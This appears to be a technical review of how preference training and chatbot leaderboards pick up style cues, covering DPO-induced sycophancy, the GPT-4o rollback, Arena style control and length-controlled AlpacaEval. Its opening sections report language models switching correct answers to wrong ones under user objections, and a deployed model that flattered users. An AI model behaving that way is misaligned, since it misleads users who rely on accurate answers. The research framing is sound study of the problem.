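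The sycophancy test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. After the model answered correctly, the user objected with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is the percentage of conversations in which the model then switched to a wrong answer. All 49 models in the study answered every question correctly at first, so the rates do not reflect differences in initial accuracy.

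OLMo-3-7B's rate rose from 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 31.6% after DPO, and it stayed near that level in the final stage of reinforcement learning. When Blank and colleagues repeated DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone, the rate reached 38.1% in their detailed results, though their main text gives 35%. DPO on the other large part of the data, for which GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 models, raised the rate only to 21.1%.

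Qwen3-32B switched answers in 13.6% of the conversations, and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6%. The student was therefore almost three times as sycophantic as the teacher whose responses it was trained to prefer. The bold-text model similarly went far beyond three sections.

### How neutral pairs could carry sycophancy

The training pairs contain almost nothing that resembles the test. Only 4% come from multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact. The model did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. An LLM judge graded how far each response endorsed the user's position, and chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same average grade. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The result therefore cannot be due to labels that reward agreement with false beliefs, which is the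 cause Shapira and colleagues analysed.

Blank and colleagues instead derive a prediction from the DPO objective. Let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers assign to a response. Because the teacher alone determines the label, the score that best fits the pairs is the logarithm of $p_C/p_R$, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO's score is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a perfectly fitted student would satisfy

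$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student moves towards whatever the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected one, even if both do it rarely. This rule applies only to the kinds of prompts in the training data. How the student responds to other prompts, such as a user's objection, depends on how it generalizes, which researchers have to test.

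For this test, the researchers trained 15 students using different pairings of teachers from the same model family. They compared each student's sycophancy rate with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the chosen and rejected teachers' own sycophancy rates. This log-ratio explained 76% of the variation between students. Seven of the pairings show both the pattern and its exceptions. The student's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

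| Chosen teacher (own rate) | Rejected teacher (own rate) | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |

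Larger models are often more sycophantic, so most pairings cannot separate the effect of the teachers' sycophancy from that of their size. The OLMo 2 pairing can, because its smaller model is more sycophantic. Preferring the smaller model's responses raised the student's rate of sycophancy, which supports sycophancy as the explanation. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is slightly less sycophantic than the 4-billion-parameter one, and preferring its responses still almost doubled the student's rate. The Llama pairing also produced a large increase, although its teachers had similar rates.

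Another ability that improves with size, perhaps instruction following, probably contributes too. Several of the objections are commands such as "Try again", so a student that learns to follow commands more readily may change its answer for that reason.

The effect also depends on the kind of objection. When the user named a wrong answer, OLMo-3-7B gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. Training on delta-learning pairs raised the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in from 11.4% to 27.0% when the user objected without naming an answer, but lowered it from 71.4% to 59.7% when the user named a wrong one. Blank and colleagues base their conclusions on objections that name no answer, so those conclusions should not be extended to sycophancy in general.

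That may help explain why Yang and colleagues, who tested opinion questions on the same model families, found that preference training often left sycophancy unchanged or reduced it. The pairs also differ between pipelines. Tülu 3's original preference data came from a larger pool of models and lowered its rate in Blank and colleagues' test from 11.4% to 7.0%.

### Imitation compared with contrast

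The student could have become more sycophantic just by imitating the chosen responses. To check this, Blank and colleagues fine-tuned it on only the chosen responses from the full OLMo 3 preference data. They also replaced DPO with six other objectives that use both chosen and rejected responses.

| Training on the OLMo 3 preference data | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | 21.3% |
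| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

Imitation produced a little under half the increase that DPO did. All six alternatives produced at least as large an increase as DPO, so the effect does not depend on the details of DPO's loss. The effect also does not require paired responses, since it appeared with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which treats each response separately as desirable or undesirable.

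The ranking of the methods is less certain because they used different learning rates and some damaged the student. Almost half of the student's replies to the user's objection contained no readable answer after APO-Down, as did 27% after IPO.

### Why removing 60,000 pairs did little

Blank and colleagues tested whether a few bad examples had caused the student's sycophancy by deleting the training pairs that seemed most responsible. They first computed how DPO had changed the student's internal activations on the test questions. For each training pair, they then computed the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses, and they deleted the pairs whose difference most closely matched the direction of this change. Deleting up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs did not meaningfully reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work deleting 30,000 pairs by the same method had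 removed 63% of another unwanted behaviour.

Experiments with random subsets of the delta-learning pairs help explain this. The student's rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. Even if all 60,000 deleted pairs had come from the delta-learning part, 65,000 of its 125,000 pairs would remain, and a random sample of that size should produce a rate of nearly 30%. Filtering could therefore work only if the deleted pairs contained much more of the signal than the same number of random pairs would.

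The filter may have picked the wrong pairs, so the researchers ran a second test. They looked for pairs in which an instruction to yield to social pressure made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000 under OLMo 3's settings, and less than three percentage points more under another set. In an older dataset, Tülu 2.5, the same method did find pairs that increased sycophancy. Together, the two tests suggest that the signal is spread thinly across the delta-learning data, so developers could not find and delete it with a simple search, as they can with bold text.

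### A cue that the researchers did not intend

Researchers can also introduce a style cue by accident. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, studied whether a reward model that learns to prefer harmful advice in one field will prefer it in others. For comparison, they trained Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was chosen. The chosen answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedge words, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, compared with none of the rejected answers.

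The researchers then tested this reward model on 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice. The correlation between the difference in hedge words and the difference in reward rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 afterwards. The model already favoured longer responses before training.

The reward model also began to prefer some harmful advice, ranking the harmful response higher in 9.5% of these pairs, up from none before. Puri and Prakash suggest hedging as a possible reason, because the harmful responses contained more hedge words on average. On another 800 pairs, where the harmful responses contained fewer hedge words, the model preferred them only 0.1% of the time. This fits the explanation, but the sound responses also kept a larger lead in reward on those pairs, which made reversals less likely whatever the cause.

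The chosen answers contained more hedges than the rejected ones, but they were also longer, vaguer and more reassuring. Hedge words made up 4.4% of the tokens in the chosen answers and 4.1% in the rejected ones, so the chosen answers had more hedges mostly because they were longer. In one printed example, the rejected answer hedges more. The study therefore shows that the model's response to hedging changed, but not which feature of the training pairs changed it.

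### Cues that leave accuracy unchanged

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on data with planted cues. They trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data where the cue appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The cues included particular words, dates and restricted answers, but not tone or markdown. The table gives average accuracy across the three model sizes, first at 10% and then at 90%.

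| Task and cue | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: the chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

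The words and dates, which most resemble style cues, barely affected accuracy. The models may still have learned to add them, because a correct answer with an unnecessary date still counts as correct, and the accuracy figures do not show how often the cues appeared in the output. In the last row, the cue replaces the answer, and imitating it caused a large drop in accuracy.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO resist the cue better in mathematics and that supervised fine-tuning resists it better on document questions. But most of the gaps between the methods already exist when only 10% of examples contain the cue, so they are weak evidence of resistance to it. Supervised fine-tuning also used three passes through the data and a higher learning rate than DPO, which used one pass. DPO's accuracy on document questions stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the cue, which may mean that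 it changed the models very little.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A similar failure occurred in ChatGPT without pairwise labels. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

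Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one response at a time, so the signal that OpenAI singled out was not pairwise. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. The company had changed several things at once, and its account does not report a version of the update trained without the ratings, so we cannot tell from it how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

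## Style control in Arena rankings

Pairwise votes are also used to rank finished models, and the style cues that influence training labels can influence these votes too. The best-known such ranking comes from Arena, a website first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. In August 2024 its operators published a second version of the ranking, adjusted for the length and markdown of the responses. Their method, style control, keeps the votes unchanged and adds the style differences between the two responses to the regression that turns votes into scores.

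### From votes to scores

Arena hides the two models' names in each comparison, or battle, until the user votes. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes from users who already know the names do not count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two filters that Arena strengthened in July 2025. One caps how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. The other removes conversations in which a user tries to find out a model's name, which make up less than 4%. Neither filter prevents a regular user from recognising a model by its layout or tone.

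Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes by logistic regression. The post that introduced style control, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), gives the details. LMSYS is the research group that started Chatbot Arena. The matrix $X$ has one row for each of the $n$ battles and one column for each model. A row contains 1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome $Y_i$ is 1 if the left-hand model wins battle $i$ and 0 otherwise. Three battles between models A, B and C might look like this:

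$$X=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&0&1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad X\beta=\begin{bmatrix}\beta_A-\beta_B\\ \beta_C-\beta_A\\ \beta_B-\beta_C\end{bmatrix}$$

In the first battle A is on the left and beats B. In the second C is on the left and loses to A, and in the third B beats C. The number $\beta_m$ is the strength of model $m$, and multiplying $X$ by $\beta$ gives the left-hand model's lead in each battle. The regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable:

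$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta),\,Y_i\big),\qquad \ell(p,y)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here $X_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix, and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the predicted probability $p$ is close to the outcome.

As with rewards, only differences between strengths matter, so Arena can choose any zero point and unit. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a copy of Arena's older code, which uses the Elo scale with scores starting at 1,000. A 400-point difference on that scale means ten-to-one odds, so one unit of log-odds equals $400/\ln 10 \approx 173.7$ points.

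Some models appear in many more battles than others. LMArena selects a model more often if its score is high or still uncertain, and older models have had more time to collect votes. To offset this, it gives less weight to the kinds of battle that occur most often. The weights make the scores less precise, so more confidence intervals overlap and more models share a rank.

### Adding style to the regression

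Style control adds a second matrix, $Z$, which also has one row per battle. Each column measures how the left-hand response differs from the right-hand one on one style feature. The 2024 version has four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. A second set of coefficients, $\gamma$, has one number for each feature. The regression estimates both sets together:

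$$\hat\beta,\hat\gamma=\arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta+Z_i^\top\gamma),\,Y_i\big)$$

For a battle between model $a$ on the left and model $b$ on the right, the log-odds that $a$ wins are

$$(\beta_a-\beta_b)+\gamma_{\text{length}}z_{\text{length}}+\gamma_{\text{headers}}z_{\text{headers}}+\gamma_{\text{bold}}z_{\text{bold}}+\gamma_{\text{lists}}z_{\text{lists}}$$

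When the two responses are equal on all four features, the style terms are zero and only $\beta_a-\beta_b$ remains. The adjusted score therefore estimates how a model would do against rivals whose responses matched its own in length and markdown. The unadjusted score better predicts how often users prefer the responses a model actually writes.

This regression has the same form as the simplified DPO model that Moya and colleagues analysed, except that it uses a single constant for each language model instead of measured quality. It therefore does not account for whether a particular response was right.

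The regression can estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately because the relative length of two models' responses varies from battle to battle. Suppose A beats B in 56% of the battles in which A's response is one standard deviation longer, and in 44% of those in which it is one standard deviation shorter. The result then depends on length rather than on which model wrote the response, so the regression gives the two models equal strength and length a coefficient of about 0.25. If A's response were always longer by the same amount, the votes between these two models would not be enough to separate the effect of length from that of quality. The regression would then have to estimate the length coefficient from battles between other models.

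### Measuring a difference in length

LMSYS defines each style feature as

$$z=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the token counts, or the counts of a markdown element, in the two responses. The denominator makes the difference relative. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1020, or about 0.02. Responses of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but their fraction is 20/60, or about 0.33. A reader would hardly notice the first difference, while in the second case one response is twice as long as the other. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, by contrast, divides the difference by its standard deviation across comparisons, which would treat the two gaps as equal.

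The fraction depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. It is 0.33 when one response is twice as long as the other, 0.5 when it is three times as long and 0.82 when it is ten times as long. Because the fraction cannot exceed 1, a few extremely long responses have limited influence on the estimate.

The formula works less well for markdown counts. As written, it gives 1 whenever one response has lists and the other has none, whether the first has one list or ten. It is also undefined when neither response has lists, so the code needs a rule for that case, but the post does not describe one.

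The post also doesn't define "normalize". The usual meaning is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which fits LMSYS's remark that normalization makes the coefficients comparable. If so, a coefficient gives the change in log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation. How many extra words that is depends on the spread of the data. For example, if the standard deviation of the length fraction were 0.33, a difference of one standard deviation would mean that one response was about twice as long as its rival.

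### The first coefficients

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with the markdown features alone and with length alone:

| Style feature | All four features | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Take two equally strong models whose responses have the same markdown but differ in length by one standard deviation. With all four features in the regression, the longer response wins with probability

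$$\sigma(0.249)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.249}}\approx 0.56$$

This advantage equals $0.249\times 173.7\approx 43$ points on the Elo-type scale. A one-standard-deviation advantage equals about 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text. A response with all four advantages would win 58% of the time.

If model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, its unadjusted lead is about 70 points. If A's responses are always one standard deviation longer than B's and otherwise similar in style, style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves A with a lead of 27.

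Forty-three points can be a large difference near the top of the ranking. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the newer code behind the leaderboard, includes an example that ranks models on votes released in July 2025, without style control. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points, the second model has 1,098 and the tenth has 1,061, which puts 37 points between second and tenth place.

Without length in the regression, the coefficient on lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111. Responses with more lists tend to be longer, so when length is missing, the coefficient on lists includes part of the preference for longer responses. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. As a rough approximation,

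$$0.111\approx 0.031+0.249\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in length, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more lists. The published coefficients imply that $\delta$ is about 0.32, and that about 70% of the apparent effect of lists comes from length. The relation would be exact in an ordinary linear regression, but it is only approximate here.

Omitting markdown raises the length coefficient much less, from 0.249 to 0.267, because the markdown coefficients are small. LMSYS therefore calls length the dominant style factor and the markdown effects second-order. It also warns that length may correlate with quality, since a step-by-step explanation can make a response both longer and better.

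### Which models moved

LMSYS introduced the adjustment partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Five models that shared sixth place before the adjustment ranked between 4th and 18th after it. The table's last column covers hard prompts, a separate leaderboard category.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Markdown only | All four features | Hard prompts, before and after |
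|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August test version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 → 7 |
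| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Grok-2-mini fell twelve places and GPT-4o-mini fell five, while Claude 3 Opus rose six. After the adjustment, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a test version of Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first on hard prompts. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but controlling for all four features left it sixth overall and raised it only one place on hard prompts.

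Claude 3 Opus rose much further under the markdown adjustment than under the length adjustment, even though length has the larger coefficient. The change in a model's score depends on the coefficient multiplied by the model's average style difference from its opponents. Opus probably used much less markdown than its opponents, and the markdown-only coefficients also include some of the effect of length. Controlling for length raised the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro two places, while controlling for markdown lowered it three, which suggests that its responses were relatively short and heavily formatted. With both adjustments, it stayed tenth.

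Ranks can make these changes look larger than they are. Many models have similar scores, so a small adjustment can move a model past several others. A model can also change rank because other models' scores change. The published tables do not include the scores.

### Tone and emojis

Newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) examined whether this helped them win votes. The analysis, called sentiment control, added the number of emojis and five categories of tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned one tone to the chatbot's responses in each conversation, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was cheerful or gloomy.

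| Feature | Coefficient with length and markdown in the regression | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

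LMArena hypothesised that tone and emojis might matter as much as formatting and length. The tone coefficients are about as large as those for markdown, but the length coefficient, which had barely changed since August 2024, is more than five times the largest of them. These comparisons are approximate because LMArena does not state in the post how it scaled the tone variables.

The emoji coefficient is close to zero, but GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred versions with emojis in Zhang and colleagues' rewriting test. A developer who relied on that judge could therefore overestimate how much Arena's voters like emojis. Part of the difference may come from the methods, because the regression compares responses of similar tone, while adding emojis can also make a response sound more cheerful.

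Each chatbot gets exactly one tone label per conversation, so the five tone differences in a battle add up to zero. The votes therefore measure only how well each tone does relative to the others. The coefficient for very positive tone is larger when the regression omits length and markdown, which suggests that very positive responses also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

LMArena also calculated how often each tone won against each of the others, without adjusting for length or for the models involved:

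| Comparison | First tone's win rate |
|---|---|
| Very positive against neutral | 64% |
| Very positive against negative | 78% |
| Positive against neutral | 59% |
| Neutral against negative | 64% |
| Very negative against neutral | 54% |
| Very negative against negative | 65% |

A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of almost 100 points. The tone coefficients seem much too small to produce such a lead, so most of it probably comes from the length of the enthusiastic responses and the strength of the models that wrote them.

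Arena concludes that voters tend to prefer responses that express emotion, whether positive or negative, to dry, factual ones. The figures only partly support this, since neutral responses easily beat negative ones. Very negative responses did better, and Arena suggests that some users had asked for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

Tone can also be related to correctness. One of LMArena's examples of a negative response criticises the user for including an unnecessary detail in a riddle about siblings, then answers that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. A voter could reject that response because the answer is wrong. The example of a very negative response correctly denies that Egypt was ever transported across the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense, so its tone comes partly from rejecting a false premise.

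Controlling for style and sentiment features together lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, so tone may not have been the main reason for these changes.

### From an optional ranking to the default

LMSYS first published the adjusted ranking beside the ordinary one and planned to extend it to every category. In April 2025, LMArena still used "overall ranking" for the unadjusted version. On 26 August, Arena announced that its leaderboard for models with web search would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry, without style control, because style had different effects in search than in chat. This exception suggests that style control was already the default for chat. Arena's changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so Arena probably made it between April and mid-July.

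When Arena released the full history of its rankings in 2026, the text, vision, search and document leaderboards each had one version with style control and one without. The leaderboards for web development, images and video had only one version. LMArena had planned to add sentiment control to every category, but no leaderboard had a separate version with it, and it does not appear in the changelog. The changelog also lists no changes to the four original style features, which suggests that they are still in use.

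In May 2026 Arena used the same method to correct two biases unrelated to length or markdown. It had started turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly selected models. In these battles the response on the left had an advantage, and so did any model from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a variable for each bias to the regressions for text, vision, search and documents. It did not explain the second bias, but users may have preferred a response whose style matched the earlier turns.

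Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that, like Arena, uses the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts for style. It controls for response length, markdown and loading time. Loading time is a feature of the service rather than the text, but it can also affect votes.

An undated copy of the Arena leaderboard on Hugging Face, with models from early 2025, shows ranks with and without style control. Grok-3-Preview-02-24 is joint first without it and third with it. LLM Reference, a website that republishes Arena's scores, labels the style-controlled text ranking as the default view for October 2026. In the 22 October edition, Gemini 4 Argon ranks first with 1,517 points, Muse Spark 1.3 is tenth with 1,496 and GPT-6.1 Sol is 27th with 1,480. If voters still reward length as they did in April 2025, a length advantage of one standard deviation is worth about 41 points,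 more than the 37-point gap between first and 27th place.

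## What style-adjusted rankings can and cannot separate

A style-adjusted score estimates how responses would compare if they had equal length and markdown, which can differ from what users choose in practice. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model. Visitors then compared these assistants with one another and with NVIDIA's own assistant, built on the same base. In the second round, NVIDIA's assistant scored 1,134 points and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra scored 1,041. After style control they were about level, at 1,054 and 1,061. But in an extra round of 65 battles between the two, voters chose NVIDIA's assistant 39 times and GPT-6 Astra's 18 times.

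Both results can be right. Voters preferred NVIDIA's responses as written, and the regression predicts that this preference would disappear if the two assistants' responses matched in style. The votes do not show whether the extra length and formatting in NVIDIA's responses were useful or just padding.

### Length as a confounder and as a mediator

Suppose we want to know how much a response's content, meaning its correctness and the explanation it gives, affects the vote. Length can enter the picture in two ways. An arrow means "affects":

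```
     Confounder                Mediator

       length                   length
       /    \                   ^    \
      v      v                 /      v
  content --> vote         content --> vote
```

Adjusting for length is right when length affects both a response's content and the vote. For example, if a developer raises the word limit, the model has room to explain more, and the sheer length may also impress some voters. But content can also affect length. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer because it explains more, and a voter may judge its thoroughness by its length. In that case, adjusting for length removes part of the credit that the explanation earned. A large set of battles will contain both kinds of response.

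Arena's regression has no variable for content, so its length coefficient can include the effect of content even if no voter cares about length. Suppose voters care only whether a response shows its working, which adds 1 to the log-odds of a win, and a response with working is always two standard deviations longer than one without. If most models show their working only some of the time, the regression will give length a coefficient of 0.5. If model A always shows its working and model B never does, A wins 73% of their battles, but style control subtracts $2\times 0.5=1$ from A's lead and gives the two models equal scores.

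Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this limit in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced style control, and call their analysis observational. They hoped to run "prospective randomized trials" of length and markdown. In a trial of length, Arena would randomly show each voter either the short or the long version of a response.

No such trial appears to have followed. LMArena's analysis of tone in April 2025 was again observational. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, September 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from the French arena compar:IA and concluded that separating bias from quality still requires an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. The nearest substitute is Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting test, in which people chose the longer version of a response to an Arena prompt only about a third of the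 time. This suggests that much of long responses' advantage on Arena comes from their content. However, the judges were crowd workers reading other people's prompts, and responses a model lengthened on request may contain more padding than ordinary long ones.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats length as an undesirable mediator. In AlpacaEval, a model responds to 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates the probability that each response is better than a baseline model's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the model's responses were the same length as the baseline's.

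To answer this, they fit a generalized linear model, in this case a logistic regression, to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$q=\sigma\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi_m\tanh\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\Big)$$

The first term is the general difference in strength. In the second, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ is the effect of length. The function tanh flattens out, so a response gains little from becoming even longer once it is already much longer than its rival. The third term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline, with $d_x$ as the difficulty. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

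$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\big)\big]$$

Unlike Arena, Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate length effect $\phi_m$ for each model. This keeps old scores fixed when a new model joins the leaderboard, but a developer could exploit it by cutting responses short wherever the model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the correction would raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength before it attributes them to length.

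They tested the method by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in per cent, before and after length control, for four models, all long since superseded:

| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction on length | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
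| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction works best for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varies by 41.4 points without it and by 9.7 with it, and Mixtral's variation almost disappears. For Claude 2.1 the range shrinks only from 15.2 to 12.1 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly, although it shrinks as a fraction of the win rate, which the correction raises. Some variation should remain, because a model that must be brief may leave out something useful, and a fair judge should then prefer its longer response.

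### Agreement with Arena and with benchmarks

Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the increase, so it could be due to chance. They call Arena a silver standard because its users may respond to surface features more than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

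Dubois and colleagues found that removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval brought it closer to the Arena ranking, even though the Arena ranking they used predates style control and so included whatever advantage voters gave to long responses. The most likely explanation is that the GPT-4 Turbo judge favored long responses more than Arena's voters did. Open models trained with RLHF also lost the most places, which would fit developers having tuned them to score well with the judge. A higher correlation with Arena therefore shows that the metric predicts human votes better, which is weak evidence that it measures substance.

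Comparing the rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on votes is more informative. Zilinskas and colleagues ranked 116 models in three ways: unadjusted, adjusted for formatting, and adjusted further for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. They then calculated rank correlations with other rankings, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

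| Compared with | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| Arena, unadjusted | 49 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Arena, style-controlled | 49 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.735 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with each of the study's seven capability benchmarks and slightly raised it with Arena. None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from zero. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the correlation between their ten assistants' benchmark results and human ratings was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

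Stronger models may format more. On compar:IA, a model's average use of bold text, lists and headers correlated with its unadjusted rating at 0.60. If stronger models do format more, removing the effect of formatting also removes some information about skill. However, the correlation cannot show that they do, because the ratings come from votes that may themselves reward formatting.

An adjusted ranking can also look right without passing an independent test. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first place on compar:IA's live leaderboard and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many readers would find the adjusted order more plausible. Zilinskas and colleagues attribute such expectations to prior beliefs and other evaluations. Neither model was among the 38 they could match to the Epoch index, so their comparison with that index could not test these two changes.

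### SEAL Showdown and the effect of waiting

Scale AI collects votes for SEAL Showdown inside its own chat application. The application occasionally shows users a second response beside the one from the model they are talking to, without naming either model. The regression includes variables for length, markdown, loading time and the model already in the conversation.

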